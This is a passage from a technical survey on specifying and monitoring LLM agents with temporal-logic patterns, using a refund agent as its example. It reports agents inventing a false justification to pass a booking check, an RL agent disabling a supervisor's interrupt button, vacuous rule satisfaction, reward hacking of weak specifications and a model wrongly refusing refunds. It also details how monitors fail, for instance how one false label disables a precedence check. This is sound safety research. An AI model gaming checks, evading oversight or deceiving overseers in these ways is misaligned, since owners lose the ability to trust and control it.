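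*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the translator must relate each sentence to its context. The best system produced a grammatical formula 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% of its formulas were equivalent to the correct one. NL2TL scored 6.8%, even though equivalence is a more lenient standard than an exact match. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 15% with five examples in the prompt. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, which would probably do much better.

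In the same test, automatic checks missed most of the best system's errors. Its output was grammatical, possible to satisfy and not trivially true in 86.2% of cases, but correct in only 27.8%, so at least 58% of the output passed all three checks and was wrong.

Success rates also vary widely between requirements. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), six models each translated 15 requirements five times, and about 75% of the attempts were correct. The models translated two requirements correctly every time, but the hardest only 17% of the time. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of 1,475 formulas, models succeed less often as sentences get longer and formulas get larger or more deeply nested. The four patterns are small and shallow, so they should be among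 the easier cases. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that small models improve when software restricts their output to valid LTL grammar and supplies similar solved examples.

### One sentence, three formulas

All these scores assume that each sentence has one correct formula. Suppose that a manual tells the refund agent to "get approval before refunds". There are at least three ways to read this:

1. ¬refund W approval. The agent may not issue a refund until the first approval.
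2. (¬refund W approval) ∧ □(refund → X(¬refund W approval)). Every refund needs a new approval.
3. ¬refund U approval. The agent may not issue a refund until the first approval, and it has to get an approval in every conversation.

| Trace | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Formula 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| request, approval, refund, confirmation | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| request, refund, approval, confirmation | violated | violated | violated |
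| request, approval, refund, refund, confirmation | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| request, lookup, reply | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

The formulas give the same result on the first two traces, which are the obvious tests. The third trace tests whether one approval covers several refunds, and the fourth tests whether the agent must ask a supervisor even when the customer is owed nothing. A better translator could not answer either question from the sentence alone, but it could notice the ambiguity and ask.

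### MENTOR's translation loop

MENTOR, the system by Anand and colleagues that blocks calls and suggests better ones, relies on test traces to check its formulas. Three language-model agents turn the manual into a specification before any task begins:

1. The translator reads the manual and the list of tools, and writes LTL formulas for the order of calls and separate constraints for their arguments.
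2. The evaluator invents test traces from the manual and labels each one compliant or non-compliant.
3. An ordinary program runs the specification on these traces and reports every disagreement with the labels.
4. The translator revises the specification or contests the label by citing the manual. If it contests the label, the evaluator reviews it.
5. The orchestrator coordinates the revisions and settles any remaining disputes.

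The loop ends when the specification and the labels agree, or after a fixed number of rounds. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove the specification correct.

One reason is that the test traces are a small sample. If the evaluator writes only traces like the first two in the table above, all three formulas pass. Another reason is that the translator and the evaluator use the same manual and may misinterpret it in the same way. Claude Opus 5 ran the loop in the main experiments. If it interprets one approval as covering any number of refunds, the translator will write formula 1, the evaluator will label the third trace compliant, and the program will report no mismatch.

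Anand and colleagues tested how much the choice of model matters by having other models write the specifications and measuring the share of tasks that agents then completed correctly in all three runs. On the IT operations tasks, a Qwen3 agent scored 64% with Opus 5's specification, 34% with those from two other models, and 68% with those from a third. A Llama 3.1 agent dropped from 38% to about 10% with the two specifications that lowered the Qwen3 agent's score.

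A poor specification may be worse than none. Without any shield, Qwen3 succeeded in all five runs on 45% of these tasks, which is a stricter test, though another table in the paper gives 28%. The pattern was less clear on retail tasks, where a specification written by one of the other models gave Qwen3 a higher score than Opus 5's did, 46% against 39%.

These figures measure whether agents finish their tasks correctly, so they reveal errors in the formulas only indirectly. Nobody compared the loop with a single attempt by Opus 5, so it is also unclear how much the loop itself contributes. In the closest test, Opus 5 wrote one set of rules for AgentSpec, the enforcer with fixed rules, using the loop and another using AgentSpec's own method, which learns from a few of the benchmark's test cases. Across the 16 combinations of four agents and four domains, the loop's rules gave better results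 in six, worse in seven and equal in three. The loop did not need the test cases, which is useful when an owner has none.

### Ways to catch a wrong translation

Structured English narrows the choice of formulas, and the scores from Vienna suggest that it helps. But users still need to know what each phrase implies. Under the catalog's definition, "Approval precedes refund" allows any number of refunds after one approval, even though it sounds like a complete rule.

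Translating the formula back into English has a similar weakness. A literal version of formula 1, "no refund until an approval", is about as ambiguous as the original sentence. Greenman and colleagues noticed in their own survey that a person can turn "Red U Green" into "Red is on until Green is on" without revealing whether they understand it. The back-translation is more useful if it spells out consequences, such as "after one approval, the agent may issue any number of refunds until the conversation ends". Reviewers may still approve too readily, as the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment did.

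Example traces avoid some of these problems, because the reviewer judges a concrete conversation and does not need to read the formula. Greenman and colleagues suggest that some of their participants would have avoided a mistake if they had been asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. Salamah and Gates, in *Supporting Documentation for the SPS-Prospec Case Study*, drew up such traces systematically, placing events at the start, middle and end of a scope and letting scopes overlap. One of their traces corresponds to

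request, approval, request, refund, close.

For precedence between a request and the closing of the ticket, they expected the catalog's version to accept this trace and Prospec's to reject it, but the catalog's published formula rejects it, as an earlier section showed. An owner could easily miss this ambiguity when reading the pattern's name, but not when judging the trace.

The most useful traces are those on which plausible formulas disagree. Software can find them by building an automaton for "formula 1 holds and formula 2 does not" and searching for a run that it accepts. An owner could have a language model translate a rule several times, look at one trace for each difference and decide whether the rule should allow it. For 12 of the 15 requirements in the test, every model produced a correct formula at least once in five attempts, so the candidates would usually include a correct one.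 For the hardest requirement, four of the six models never produced a correct formula, so comparing their candidates could not have revealed one.

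## How can an agent satisfy a pattern and still behave unsafely?

Even if every formula for the refund agent expresses exactly the rule its owner had in mind, the agent can still do harm without breaking any of them. A formula refers only to propositions, so it may be true of the labels but not of what happened. It may also be true because the situation it covers never arose, or because the agent took a required step in a way that defeats its purpose.

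### Wrong labels

Alamdari and colleagues measured how often six language models labelled propositions correctly in TRAC's three simulated environments. In the science exercise, all six were right 98–99% of the time. In the cooking game, the smallest model reached 87% and the others 98–99%. In the truck environment, accuracy was only 77–79%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than much smaller models. The labelling prompt covers one action at a time, but a proposition such as "this area of the truck is free" depends on earlier actions, so the models may have lacked the necessary information rather than the ability to label it correctly.

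Anand and colleagues compared labelling models indirectly, by how often agents under MENTOR then completed a task correctly in all three of three runs:

| Labelling model | Clinic, Qwen3 agent | Clinic, Gemma 4 agent | Retail, Qwen3 agent | Retail, Gemma 4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 79% | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 62% | 39% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on GPT-4.1's labels | 68% | 60% | 44% | 28% |
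| Five other open-weight models | 2–7% | 5–9% | 35–44% | 25–28% |

The choice of labelling model made little difference on the retail tasks, but the shield's usefulness on the clinic tasks depended on it. Without a shield, Qwen3 completed at least 33% of the clinic tasks correctly in all five runs, and Gemma 4 at least 23%. Requiring success in all five runs is a stricter test, so a shield with poor labels was much worse than none.

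These scores do not show which way the labels were wrong. If a labelling model misses a step that the agent has completed, the shield keeps blocking the next step and the agent gets nothing done. If the model labels a step as completed when it never happened, the shield lets a forbidden call through. Only the second error is unsafe, but both lower the score.

A better labelling model is a cheap first remedy for labelling errors, since GPT-4.1 cost between 0.3 and 1.2 cents per test case. But even a small error rate can matter for some patterns.

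### One false approval

| Pattern | Label error | What the monitor then misses |
|---|---|---|
| Absence, □¬misdirected | A missing "misdirected" | That one refund |
| Universality, □logging | A false "logging" | The gap in the log at that step |
| Response, □(refund → ◇confirmation) | A false "confirmation" | Every refund still waiting for a confirmation |
| Precedence, ¬refund W approval | A false "approval" | Every unapproved refund for the rest of the run |

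Precedence is the most fragile because, as an earlier section showed, its monitor stops checking after the first approval.

Suppose that no supervisor ever approves anything, and that the labelling model reports a false approval with probability e at each step, independently of the other steps. The probability of at least one false approval within n steps is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

| False approvals | Within 10 steps | Within 50 steps | Within 100 steps |
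|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 steps | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 steps | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 steps | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

If the labelling model is right 99% of the time, the precedence monitor will probably stop working before a 100-step run ends.

The universality rule □(refund → approved) is less fragile. Here "approved" means that an approval is in force at the current step. If the program checks this again at each refund and is wrong 1% of the time, the monitor misses 1% of unapproved refunds, however long the run is.

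In practice, a labelling model's errors are unlikely to be independent. It may misread one phrase every time and almost never make any other mistake. Its average accuracy is then a poor guide to its error rate on text from a customer who has discovered the phrase, or from an agent that has learned to write it.

The best remedy is to take the label from a record that neither the customer nor the agent can change, such as an approval field that only supervisors can edit. MENTOR partly follows this approach. An ordinary program evaluates tool names and arguments, and the language model labels only the user's request and free-text tool results. Someone has to build and maintain the connection to the record, though. An approval that a supervisor gives by phone also doesn't count until somebody enters it, so the agent will sometimes withhold a legitimate refund. The remedy also doesn't cover facts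 that exist only in the text of the conversation, such as whether a customer agreed to a fee.

### Missing labels

A labelling function can also fail to return an answer. Ferrando and Malvone (2024) point out in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* that a standard LTL monitor treats a missing proposition as false. In one of their examples, a rover inspecting a nuclear site may return to base early only if there is gamma radiation. If the radiation sensor fails and the rover turns back, the monitor reports a violation, even though there may have been radiation.

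The same convention can hide a violation of the refund agent's rule 1. If the order record fails to load, the labelling function cannot compare the two payment methods, so "misdirected" is missing from the trace and □¬misdirected accepts the refund. An earlier section also wrote this rule as □(refund → original). The two formulas are interchangeable when the labels are perfect, but here "original" is missing too, so the second formula rejects the refund. An owner can get this protection just by choosing the proposition whose absence blocks the action, but the agent then cannot issue any refunds while the order system is down.

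Ferrando and Malvone's remedy is to give each proposition two versions, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false". If neither holds, the value is unknown. The monitor can then distinguish an unknown value from compliance, but it will reach a verdict less often, and somebody has to decide what the agent may do until it does.

### Rules that never come into play

If the agent never issues a refund, it satisfies all three of its rules. Claude Opus 5.5, which refused its customers refunds in the vending-machine test, would have satisfied them too. A more dangerous agent might pay customers through a tool that the label "refund" does not cover, such as the goodwill credit mentioned earlier. The formulas would then stay true even though the agent had sent money without approval or confirmation.

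An agent can satisfy an "if-then" rule because the "if" part never becomes true. Verification researchers call this vacuous satisfaction, and an older name is "antecedent failure". It has long been a problem in model checking. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) explains that a system can pass a check without meeting the intended requirement.

The usual test is to replace part of the formula with "false" and check whether the rule still holds. In □(refund → ◇confirmation), replacing ◇confirmation gives □¬refund. A run that satisfies this stricter formula complied with the original rule only because it contained no refund. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies this test to single runs. In the precedence rule ¬refund W approval, replacing approval gives ¬refund W false, which is also equivalent to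 □¬refund.

| Trace | Rule 3 | □¬refund | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| request, lookup, reply | satisfied | satisfied | Rule 3 holds vacuously |
| request, approval, refund, confirmation | satisfied | violated | The confirmation mattered |

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measured how often trained reinforcement learning agents comply vacuously. In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes. If it steps on a square called "act", it must later visit one called "reset":

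◇goal ∧ □¬hole ∧ □(act → ◇reset).

Two eight-move routes lead to the goal. One crosses both squares and the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward, so the usual measures do not distinguish them.

Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards. An agent's vacuity score is the share of its successful runs that would still have satisfied the formula if "reset" had been impossible. The table compares this score with the average for other agents that did about equally well.

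| What the agent earned reward for | Difference in vacuity score |
|---|---|
| The task alone | −0.073 (could be chance) |
| Satisfying the formula, paid at the end | +0.237 |
| The same, plus credit for getting closer to satisfying it | −0.165 |

Agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula avoided the trigger more often than comparable agents, although the reward did not favor avoidance. Bacchiani proves that the second and third rewards have the same best policies, so the difference comes from which of several equally good routes the learner happened to find. An agent can therefore satisfy the formula vacuously even when avoiding the trigger earns no extra reward.

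In a second experiment, a taxi had to visit a maintenance location after entering a maintenance-warning situation. Under all three rewards, every trained agent avoided the warning. This may be good driving, but it doesn't show whether the agents had learned to make the visit after a warning. Both experiments used small environments and simple learning algorithms that store a value for every situation, so the rates may not carry over to larger agents.

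Similar gaps occur in checks on language-model agents. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) examines the checks that decide whether an agent has finished its work in the paper's own catalogue of several dozen automated tasks, and reports 47 that an agent could pass because the thing to be checked was absent. All 47 had already passed review. One check was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of known references, so it never examined a made-up case in a law report that was not on the list. The flaw is the same as in □(citation → genuine) when the label "citation" misses some citations, although these checks were not temporal rules.

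### What a vacuity check can and cannot do

For the refund agent, a vacuity check is a second monitor that checks □¬refund. Most conversations may rightly end without a refund, so a warning after each one would be useless, and the owner has to look at many conversations together. If 5% of customers are normally owed a refund, the chance that 100 conversations in a row contain none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so such a streak is worth investigating. This method requires knowing the normal rate, and it won't reveal an agent that withholds only some of the refunds it owes.

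Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force the trigger to occur, and preferring an agent that triggers the rule and follows it over an equally successful one that never triggers it. The tests are sensible, though they cost money to build and should run in a simulation if the trigger is harmful. The preference could backfire by favoring a taxi that gets into trouble and then visits the mechanic over one that stays out of trouble.

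A stronger remedy is to add a rule whose trigger the agent does not control:

□(owed → ◇(refund ∨ handover)).

Another rule could require the agent to issue a refund or hand the case to a person whenever a customer is owed one. Refusing every refund would then violate the rule. But whether a refund is owed depends on a judgment about the return policy and the customer's account of events, so the labels can again be wrong.

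### Compliance in form only

MENTOR's travel manual allows business class only for an urgent reason. When agents without a shield tried to book it anyway, the booking tool rejected the call with a message that business class required an urgent business need. Anand and colleagues report that the agents often then invented an urgent need.

A precedence rule such as "no business class before a stated reason" would hold in these runs, because the agent did state a reason, although an invented one. DynaGuard, a language model acting as a guard, was also unreliable, blocking the invented reason in ten runs and accepting it in two. The tool's error message probably made matters worse, because it named the missing condition and the agent could learn from it what to claim.

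Bhardwaj and colleagues use the term self-attestation for this kind of flaw, in which the agent supplies the value used to check it. Their remedy is to use a value that the agent cannot control. MENTOR's labelling model does this by recording, before the first tool call, whether the user gave an urgent reason. In one run, an agent under MENTOR still wrote a reason of its own, and MENTOR blocked the booking. MENTOR also suggests an economy ticket, which lets the agent proceed without making a false claim. This approach is less flexible, because a customer in a real conversation may mention a genuine emergency only halfway through, and the record would then need updating. It also does not protect against customers who lie.

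An agent can perform a required step and ignore the result. In the patient-intake benchmark described earlier, Qwen3 often registered patients with details that did not match its own lookups, and Llama 3.1 did the same in 48% of the runs scored as successful. Such a run satisfies "lookup before registration", although the lookup served no purpose. Under MENTOR's prompt shield, none of the runs scored as successful had this problem, because one of the shield's rules compares the registration with the lookup results.

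The refund agent could likewise ask a supervisor to approve $20 and then refund $200. To prevent this, a rule has to compare the order number and the amount in the two calls. MENTOR can express such comparisons, but the specification must state which arguments identify the order for every tool. MENTOR ignores capitalization and surrounding spaces when it compares identifiers, but it would still treat "4417" and "#4417" as different orders, so the rule would block a proper refund.

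**Reused approvals.** Precedence does not pair events one to one, so an agent can get approval for a trivial refund early on and then issue large ones all day. Approvals that each name one refund and expire after use would prevent this, but they take supervisors' time. At two minutes each, 500 refunds a day would need almost 17 hours of approvals. Exempting small refunds would reduce the work, but the agent could then split a large refund into small ones. Limiting the total requires arithmetic, which the next section covers.

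A response rule without a deadline lets the agent postpone the confirmation for as long as the run continues. Besides the deadlines and end-of-session checks covered in earlier sections, one remedy for reinforcement learning is to make a late success worth less than an early one. *DeepLTL* (2024), a method for training agents to follow many different LTL formulas, does this by discounting the reward at every step. Its agents learn to satisfy a formula quickly, but not necessarily with the highest possible probability.

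Suppose a confirmation earns 1 point and each step multiplies its value by 0.99. The agent can use a fast email service that takes one step and works 95% of the time, or a slow one that takes ten steps and works 99% of the time. The fast service is worth 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94 points on average, and the slow one 0.99 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90. The agent chooses the fast service, so five customers in a hundred get no confirmation, compared with one in a hundred for the slow service.

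### Why these gaps matter more when the agent learns

A programmer who writes a refund program by hand has no reason to look for ways to reuse an approval, so the gap in the rule does harm only if the program happens to reuse one. But a learning agent tries many behaviors during training, which reinforces those that score well. If one attempt in 10,000 finds a shortcut that satisfies the formula with less effort, a million attempts will find it about 100 times, and each success makes the agent more likely to take it again.

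Researchers call this reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the reward itself is flawed from cases where the agent exploits a fault in the environment to get around the task. For temporal rules, avoiding the trigger would be an example of the first, and the owner has to rewrite the rule. Causing the labelling function to give wrong labels would be an example of the second, and the owner has to repair the labelling.

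Temporal logic was once proposed as an answer to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) derived a robot's reward from how well its movements satisfied a formula, so the designer did not have to invent a numerical reward by hand. This removes one source of error, but the agent can then learn to exploit the formula instead.

The clearest examples come from training language models to write code that a formal verifier checks. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), one task's specification required only a non-negative answer. The model could satisfy it without solving the task, and training soon led it to short, repetitive outputs. The verifier worked correctly, but the specification was too weak. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for trivial ones, because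 an empty specification that passes verification could otherwise score higher than a meaningful attempt that fails. Both studies concern what a program computes, not the order of an agent's actions.

The evidence is thinner for temporal rules. Bacchiani's experiments show that the choice of reward affects whether agents exercise a rule, but they do not test whether more training or a more capable agent makes exploitation more common. None of the four studies of language-model agents described earlier trained its agents against the monitor, so the agents that invented urgent reasons had never been trained on that manual. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such behavior during deployment as a separate problem from what models learn to exploit in training.

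Training on a formula can also make an agent safer. In another of Bacchiani's tests, agents could reach their goal more easily by pressing a button that stopped a supervisor from interrupting them. Of the 50 agents trained on the task reward alone, 47 pressed it. None did when trained with either version of a reward based on a formula that included □¬button_pressed. That part of the formula is an absence rule about a single, easily recognized action, so an agent has no trigger to avoid and no required step to fake.

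An owner might weaken a rule, retrain the agent and compare the results to find out whether the rule influenced training. Bacchiani proves that this comparison can mislead. If some policy always satisfies the original rule, it also satisfies the weaker one, so it earns the highest possible reward under both. Any difference between the two agents may then be an accident of training.

The most direct protection is for the owner to keep some of the checks out of the reward and use them only to block actions or audit finished runs. Training then never rewards the agent for getting past them. But the agent also learns nothing from these checks, so they have to stay in place after training.

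## Which safety requirements can the four patterns not express?

Many rules that an owner might want for the refund agent do not fit absence, universality, precedence or response:

| Requirement | What the patterns lack |
|---|---|
| The agent confirms a refund within 24 hours | A clock |
| At least 99% of refunds reach the customer | Probabilities |
| The agent never refunds more than a supervisor approved for that order | Amounts and identities |
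| The agent's replies reveal nothing about another customer's data | A way to compare runs |
| An agent that pays without permission must report it | Permissions, and duties that follow a breach |
| The agent does not mislead customers | An agreed test for "misleading" |

Researchers have extended the patterns to cover time, probability and data. Requirements that compare different runs of an agent need a different kind of logic. Researchers disagree about whether temporal logic can handle permissions. A requirement that an agent not be "misleading" can't be expressed in any logic until someone defines the word.

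### Deadlines

An earlier section handled the 24-hour limit with a proposition "overdue", which the labelling function makes true when time runs out. This works, but the deadline is then in the labelling code and not in the formula.

Real-time logics put the number in the formula. Every step of the trace has a time stamp, and operators such as ◇ can have a time limit. *Bounded Response*, an entry in an online pattern collection, gives the formula

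□(φ → ◇≤τ ψ),

which means that whenever φ holds, ψ holds within the next τ time units. With φ = refund, ψ = confirmation and τ = 24 hours, this is the owner's rule.

Konrad and Cheng (2005), in *Real-time specification patterns*, built a catalog of such formulas from the timing requirements of several industrial embedded systems. They wrote each pattern in three real-time logics and added a structured English grammar. According to *Expressing Specification Patterns with TILCO*, the patterns cover durations, periodic events and the order of events in real time. For the refund agent, a duration rule might be that no fraud check stays open for more than 48 hours, and a periodic rule might be that the agent looks for new approvals at least once an hour.

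Tool support for the patterns came later. UPPAAL, a widely used model checker for real-time systems, accepts only simple formulas without nesting, so users had to build an extra automaton by hand for many of the patterns. *A Property Specification Pattern Catalog for Real-Time* (2022) automates their construction.

A monitor for a live agent also needs a timer. If the monitor runs only when the agent calls a tool, and the agent does nothing after the refund, the 24 hours can pass without a report.

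Writing a requirement in logic may be easier than working out what it means. *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* describes a feasibility study with requirements such as turning on infrared lamps at most 10 seconds after a diagnostic request. Most of the measured effort went into understanding the requirements. For the refund rule, someone similarly has to decide whether the 24 hours start when the agent calls the refund tool or when the bank accepts the payment, and whether Sundays count.

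### Probabilities

Payment services sometimes fail, so an owner may want refunds to arrive with a probability of at least 99%. The response pattern can only express the requirement that every refund arrives.

Lars Grunske published a catalog of probabilistic patterns in 2008. The logics behind such patterns attach a probability bound to a formula, and the position of the bound matters:

- P≥0.99 [□(refund → ◇received)]. With probability at least 99%, every refund in the run arrives.
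- □(refund → P≥0.99 [◇received]). Each refund has at least a 99% chance of arriving.

If a run contains 100 independent refunds that each arrive with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them arrive is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The agent satisfies the second formula but badly fails the first.

In 2015 Autili, Grunske and colleagues combined the original, real-time and probabilistic patterns into one catalog in *Aligning Qualitative, Real-Time, and Probabilistic Property Specification Patterns Using a Structured English Grammar*. An owner can use the catalog to look up a rule with both a deadline and a probability, such as "99% of refunds arrive within five days".

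No monitor can confirm such a rule from one refund. The refund arrives or it doesn't, and either outcome is possible whether the true probability is 99% or 50%. Someone has to pool many trials. If n independent trials have no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate p is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
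| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The figures for 10 and 80 trials also appear in *Local Allow, Global Deny* by Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), who tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 for several kinds of unauthorized disclosure and saw none. Even 80 clean trials are too few to support a claim of 99%. One long run may contain hundreds of refunds, but if they all go through the same payment service, a single outage can stop them all, so they are not independent trials and the formula does not apply.

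Some monitors estimate risk instead of checking a probability. Xiao and colleagues mention one, ProbGuard, which learns a model of the agent and intervenes when the predicted risk passes a threshold. The accuracy of the learned model limits how reliable its warnings can be.

### Amounts, counts and identities

A proposition is only true or false at each step, so it cannot hold a value such as an order number or a sum of money. As Anand and colleagues point out, LTL therefore cannot express numeric ranges or arguments with unlimited possible values.

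The MENTOR system keeps a separate record for each travel route because, with a single proposition "checked" for all routes, one distance check would allow bookings on every route. A short distance on one route would also forbid flights on all the others.

To keep the routes apart, MENTOR uses parameterized propositions. The rule has placeholders for the origin x and the destination y:

¬booked(x, y) W checked(x, y).

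When a call names a route, MENTOR fills in the placeholders and tracks the rule for that route separately:

| Call | Rule for Toronto–Chicago | Rule for Toronto–Montreal |
|---|---|---|
| Check Toronto–Chicago | satisfied | undecided |
| Book Toronto–Montreal | satisfied | violated |

Nobody has to list the routes in advance. The refund agent's owner can likewise write one rule for all orders, with the order number as the placeholder.

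Amounts need a condition on the arguments themselves, such as

amount ≤ approved_amount(order).

If a supervisor approved $20 and the agent proposes $200, a program can detect the violation just by checking whether the amount is at most $20. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions, can find a permitted call instead. It keeps the order number fixed, replaces 200 with a variable and searches for a value of at most 20. But $1 also meets this condition, so an owner who wants the customer to get the full approved sum has to specify that too.

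Such a condition can also compare two calls. For example, it could require the status in a patient's registration to equal the result of the latest lookup. This would rule out the faulty SOP-Bench runs described earlier, which the benchmark accepted because it ignored the calls' arguments.

**Counting.** An earlier section left open how to let a supervisor approve two refunds in advance. The rule is that the number of refunds so far never exceeds the number of approvals so far. No LTL formula can express this without a limit on unused approvals. A monitor for an LTL formula is a finite automaton with some number of states, n. Among the n + 1 runs that begin with 0, 1, 2, …, n approvals, two must leave the automaton in the same state, say those with i and j approvals, where i < j. If j refunds follow in both, the run with j approvals complies and the run with i does not, but the automaton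 gives both the same verdict.

The remedy is to keep the count outside the formula. MENTOR's language for conditions on arguments can count earlier events, so the owner can require for every refund that

count(refund) < count(approval).

In the trace "approval, approval, refund, refund, refund", the comparison is 0 < 2 at the first refund, 1 < 2 at the second and 2 < 2 at the third, so MENTOR would block only the third. Xiao and colleagues also keep counters for totals, which can stop an agent from splitting a large refund into small ones. Their counters cover one session, so a daily limit across all conversations would need a record that is kept after the session ends.

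With counters, the temporal formula is often just a universality rule, □(refund → within_limit), and the history is encoded in the proposition within_limit. This suits a monitor, but a tool that analyzes only the formula lacks information such as the fact that a running total above $200 cannot fall below $200 later.

### Requirements that no single run can settle

An absence rule can only partly express the requirement "The agent's replies reveal nothing about another customer's data." It can rule out replies that quote another customer's address, but a reply can also reveal data without quoting it.

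Suppose that a customer, Ana, asks how long her refund will take, while the agent can also see the record of another customer, Ben. Compare three agents:

| Agent | Reply if Ben is under investigation | Reply if he is not | Reveals something about Ben? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Five days" | "Five days" | No |
| B | "Three days" | "Three days" | No |
| C | "Five days" | "Three days" | Yes |

Every run of agent C is also a run of A or B. An LTL formula applies to each run separately, so a formula that accepts every run of A and B also accepts every run of C. No LTL formula can therefore permit the harmless agents A and B while ruling out the leaky agent C.

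Clarkson and Schneider coined the term "hyperproperty" in 2008 for requirements that relate several runs, as Finkbeiner (2025) recounts in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*. A hyperproperty accepts or rejects the whole collection of runs that a system can produce, not each run by itself. HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, can express many hyperproperties by naming runs with variables such as π and π′:

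∀π ∀π′. (input_π ↔ input_π′) → □(reply_π ↔ reply_π′).

For any two runs in which Ana's input is the same, the replies must be the same at every step. Agent C violates this, but so does a harmless language model that varies its wording at random. Finkbeiner also gives a version that allows randomness. It requires that, for any two runs, there is a third that combines Ben's data from the first with Ana's messages and the agent's replies from the second. This means the agent could have given Ana the same replies if Ben's record had been different.

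"Could have said" is a weak condition. An agent satisfies it even if it says "five days" 99% of the time when Ben is under investigation and 1% of the time otherwise, though that reply is strong evidence that he is under investigation. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) introduces a logic that can express limits on how much information leaks.

### Can a monitor for learning agents compare runs?

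Pandey and colleagues studied a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 in a run where the hidden reason is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 in a run where it is a confidential interview, so the offered slot leaks the reason. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged the actions one at a time in 30 trials. Eight never blocked anything. The ninth intervened in three trials, but also in one of 30 harmless control trials. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials.

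Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor of single runs can never detect this kind of leak without also raising false alarms, so the failure on single runs was not due to weak models. Because any one run could have come from a harmless agent, a monitor that must never flag a harmless agent cannot flag any run.

An owner who wants to detect such leaks therefore has three options: accept false alarms, test the agent offline with different hidden data, or compare runs during operation. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested whether a monitor could imagine the second run. Language models did no better than guessing when they had to imagine it. When they received a real second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two, they were right about 90% of the time.

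If the agent's replies vary at random, a comparison may need many reruns to distinguish a leak from noise. The monitor also needs a rule for which differences matter. In Xu's tests, comparing only the information the customer had asked for missed nearly all leaks elsewhere in the reply, while comparing everything flagged about three quarters of the clean sessions.

Reinforcement learning can use hyperproperties as training goals. *HypRL* (2025) trains groups of agents to maximize the probability of satisfying a HyperLTL formula, with rewards that depend on how close they come to satisfying it. Its tests include planning tasks and a wildfire scenario. This training does not guarantee that the agents will satisfy the formula.

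The best solution for the refund agent is probably to keep it from opening Ben's record while it talks to Ana. Pandey and colleagues note that a reply generated only from permitted information cannot depend on anything else. The owner can enforce this restriction with an ordinary absence rule, □¬opens_other_record. The rule is stricter than the original requirement because it also forbids harmless lookups, such as checking whether two accounts used the same stolen card. It also fails if Ben's data can reach the agent another way, such as through notes the agent keeps between conversations.

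### Permissions and breaches

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, questions whether LTL suits legal norms at all. A norm can be broken without ceasing to apply, and the law often says how the offender can make amends. Governatori illustrates the problem with a fictional privacy act:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
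3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the offence of collecting it. But the company was never permitted to collect personal information, so it had no right to collect the medical information either. Governatori consulted about a dozen legal professionals, who agreed.

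Governatori writes "forbidden" as "never happens". Since an act is permitted when it is not forbidden, "personal is permitted" becomes ¬□¬personal, which is equivalent to ◇personal, "personal information will be collected at some point". Part of the third norm then reads

□¬personal → □¬medical.

Because the company did collect personal information, the "if" part is false and the formula is true. The other formulas are also true, so the illegal run counts as compliant.

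Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) reply in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* that the fault is in the translation. Being allowed to do something is different from eventually doing it. They sort the runs with plain LTL formulas, given here in slightly simplified form:

| Status | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | □(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) |
| Weakly compliant | ◇(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ □((¬order ∧ personal) → ◇destroyed) ∧ □(¬order → ¬medical) |
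| Violating | ◇(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬◇destroyed))) |

Every run has exactly one status, and the disputed run is violating, as the lawyers said. In this version, permission is an ordinary proposition, "there is a court order". Xiao and colleagues similarly use a proposition that is true when the caller holds a given permission.

Governatori had already conceded that the example defeats only one formalization, but he considers it "useless" to build formulas from runs that people have already classified, because those people have then done all the legal reasoning. This objection is weaker against a monitor than against a system meant to reason about law, because an owner can do the reasoning once and the monitor can apply the result to a million conversations.

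The objection is stronger when rules change. If the act gains an exception for medical emergencies, someone using a logic designed for norms can add a rule that overrides the old one. Someone using the LTL version has to find and revise every formula the exception affects, which in this case is all three.

Duties after a breach are easy to write for the refund agent:

□(refund → approved)

□((refund ∧ ¬approved) → ◇report)

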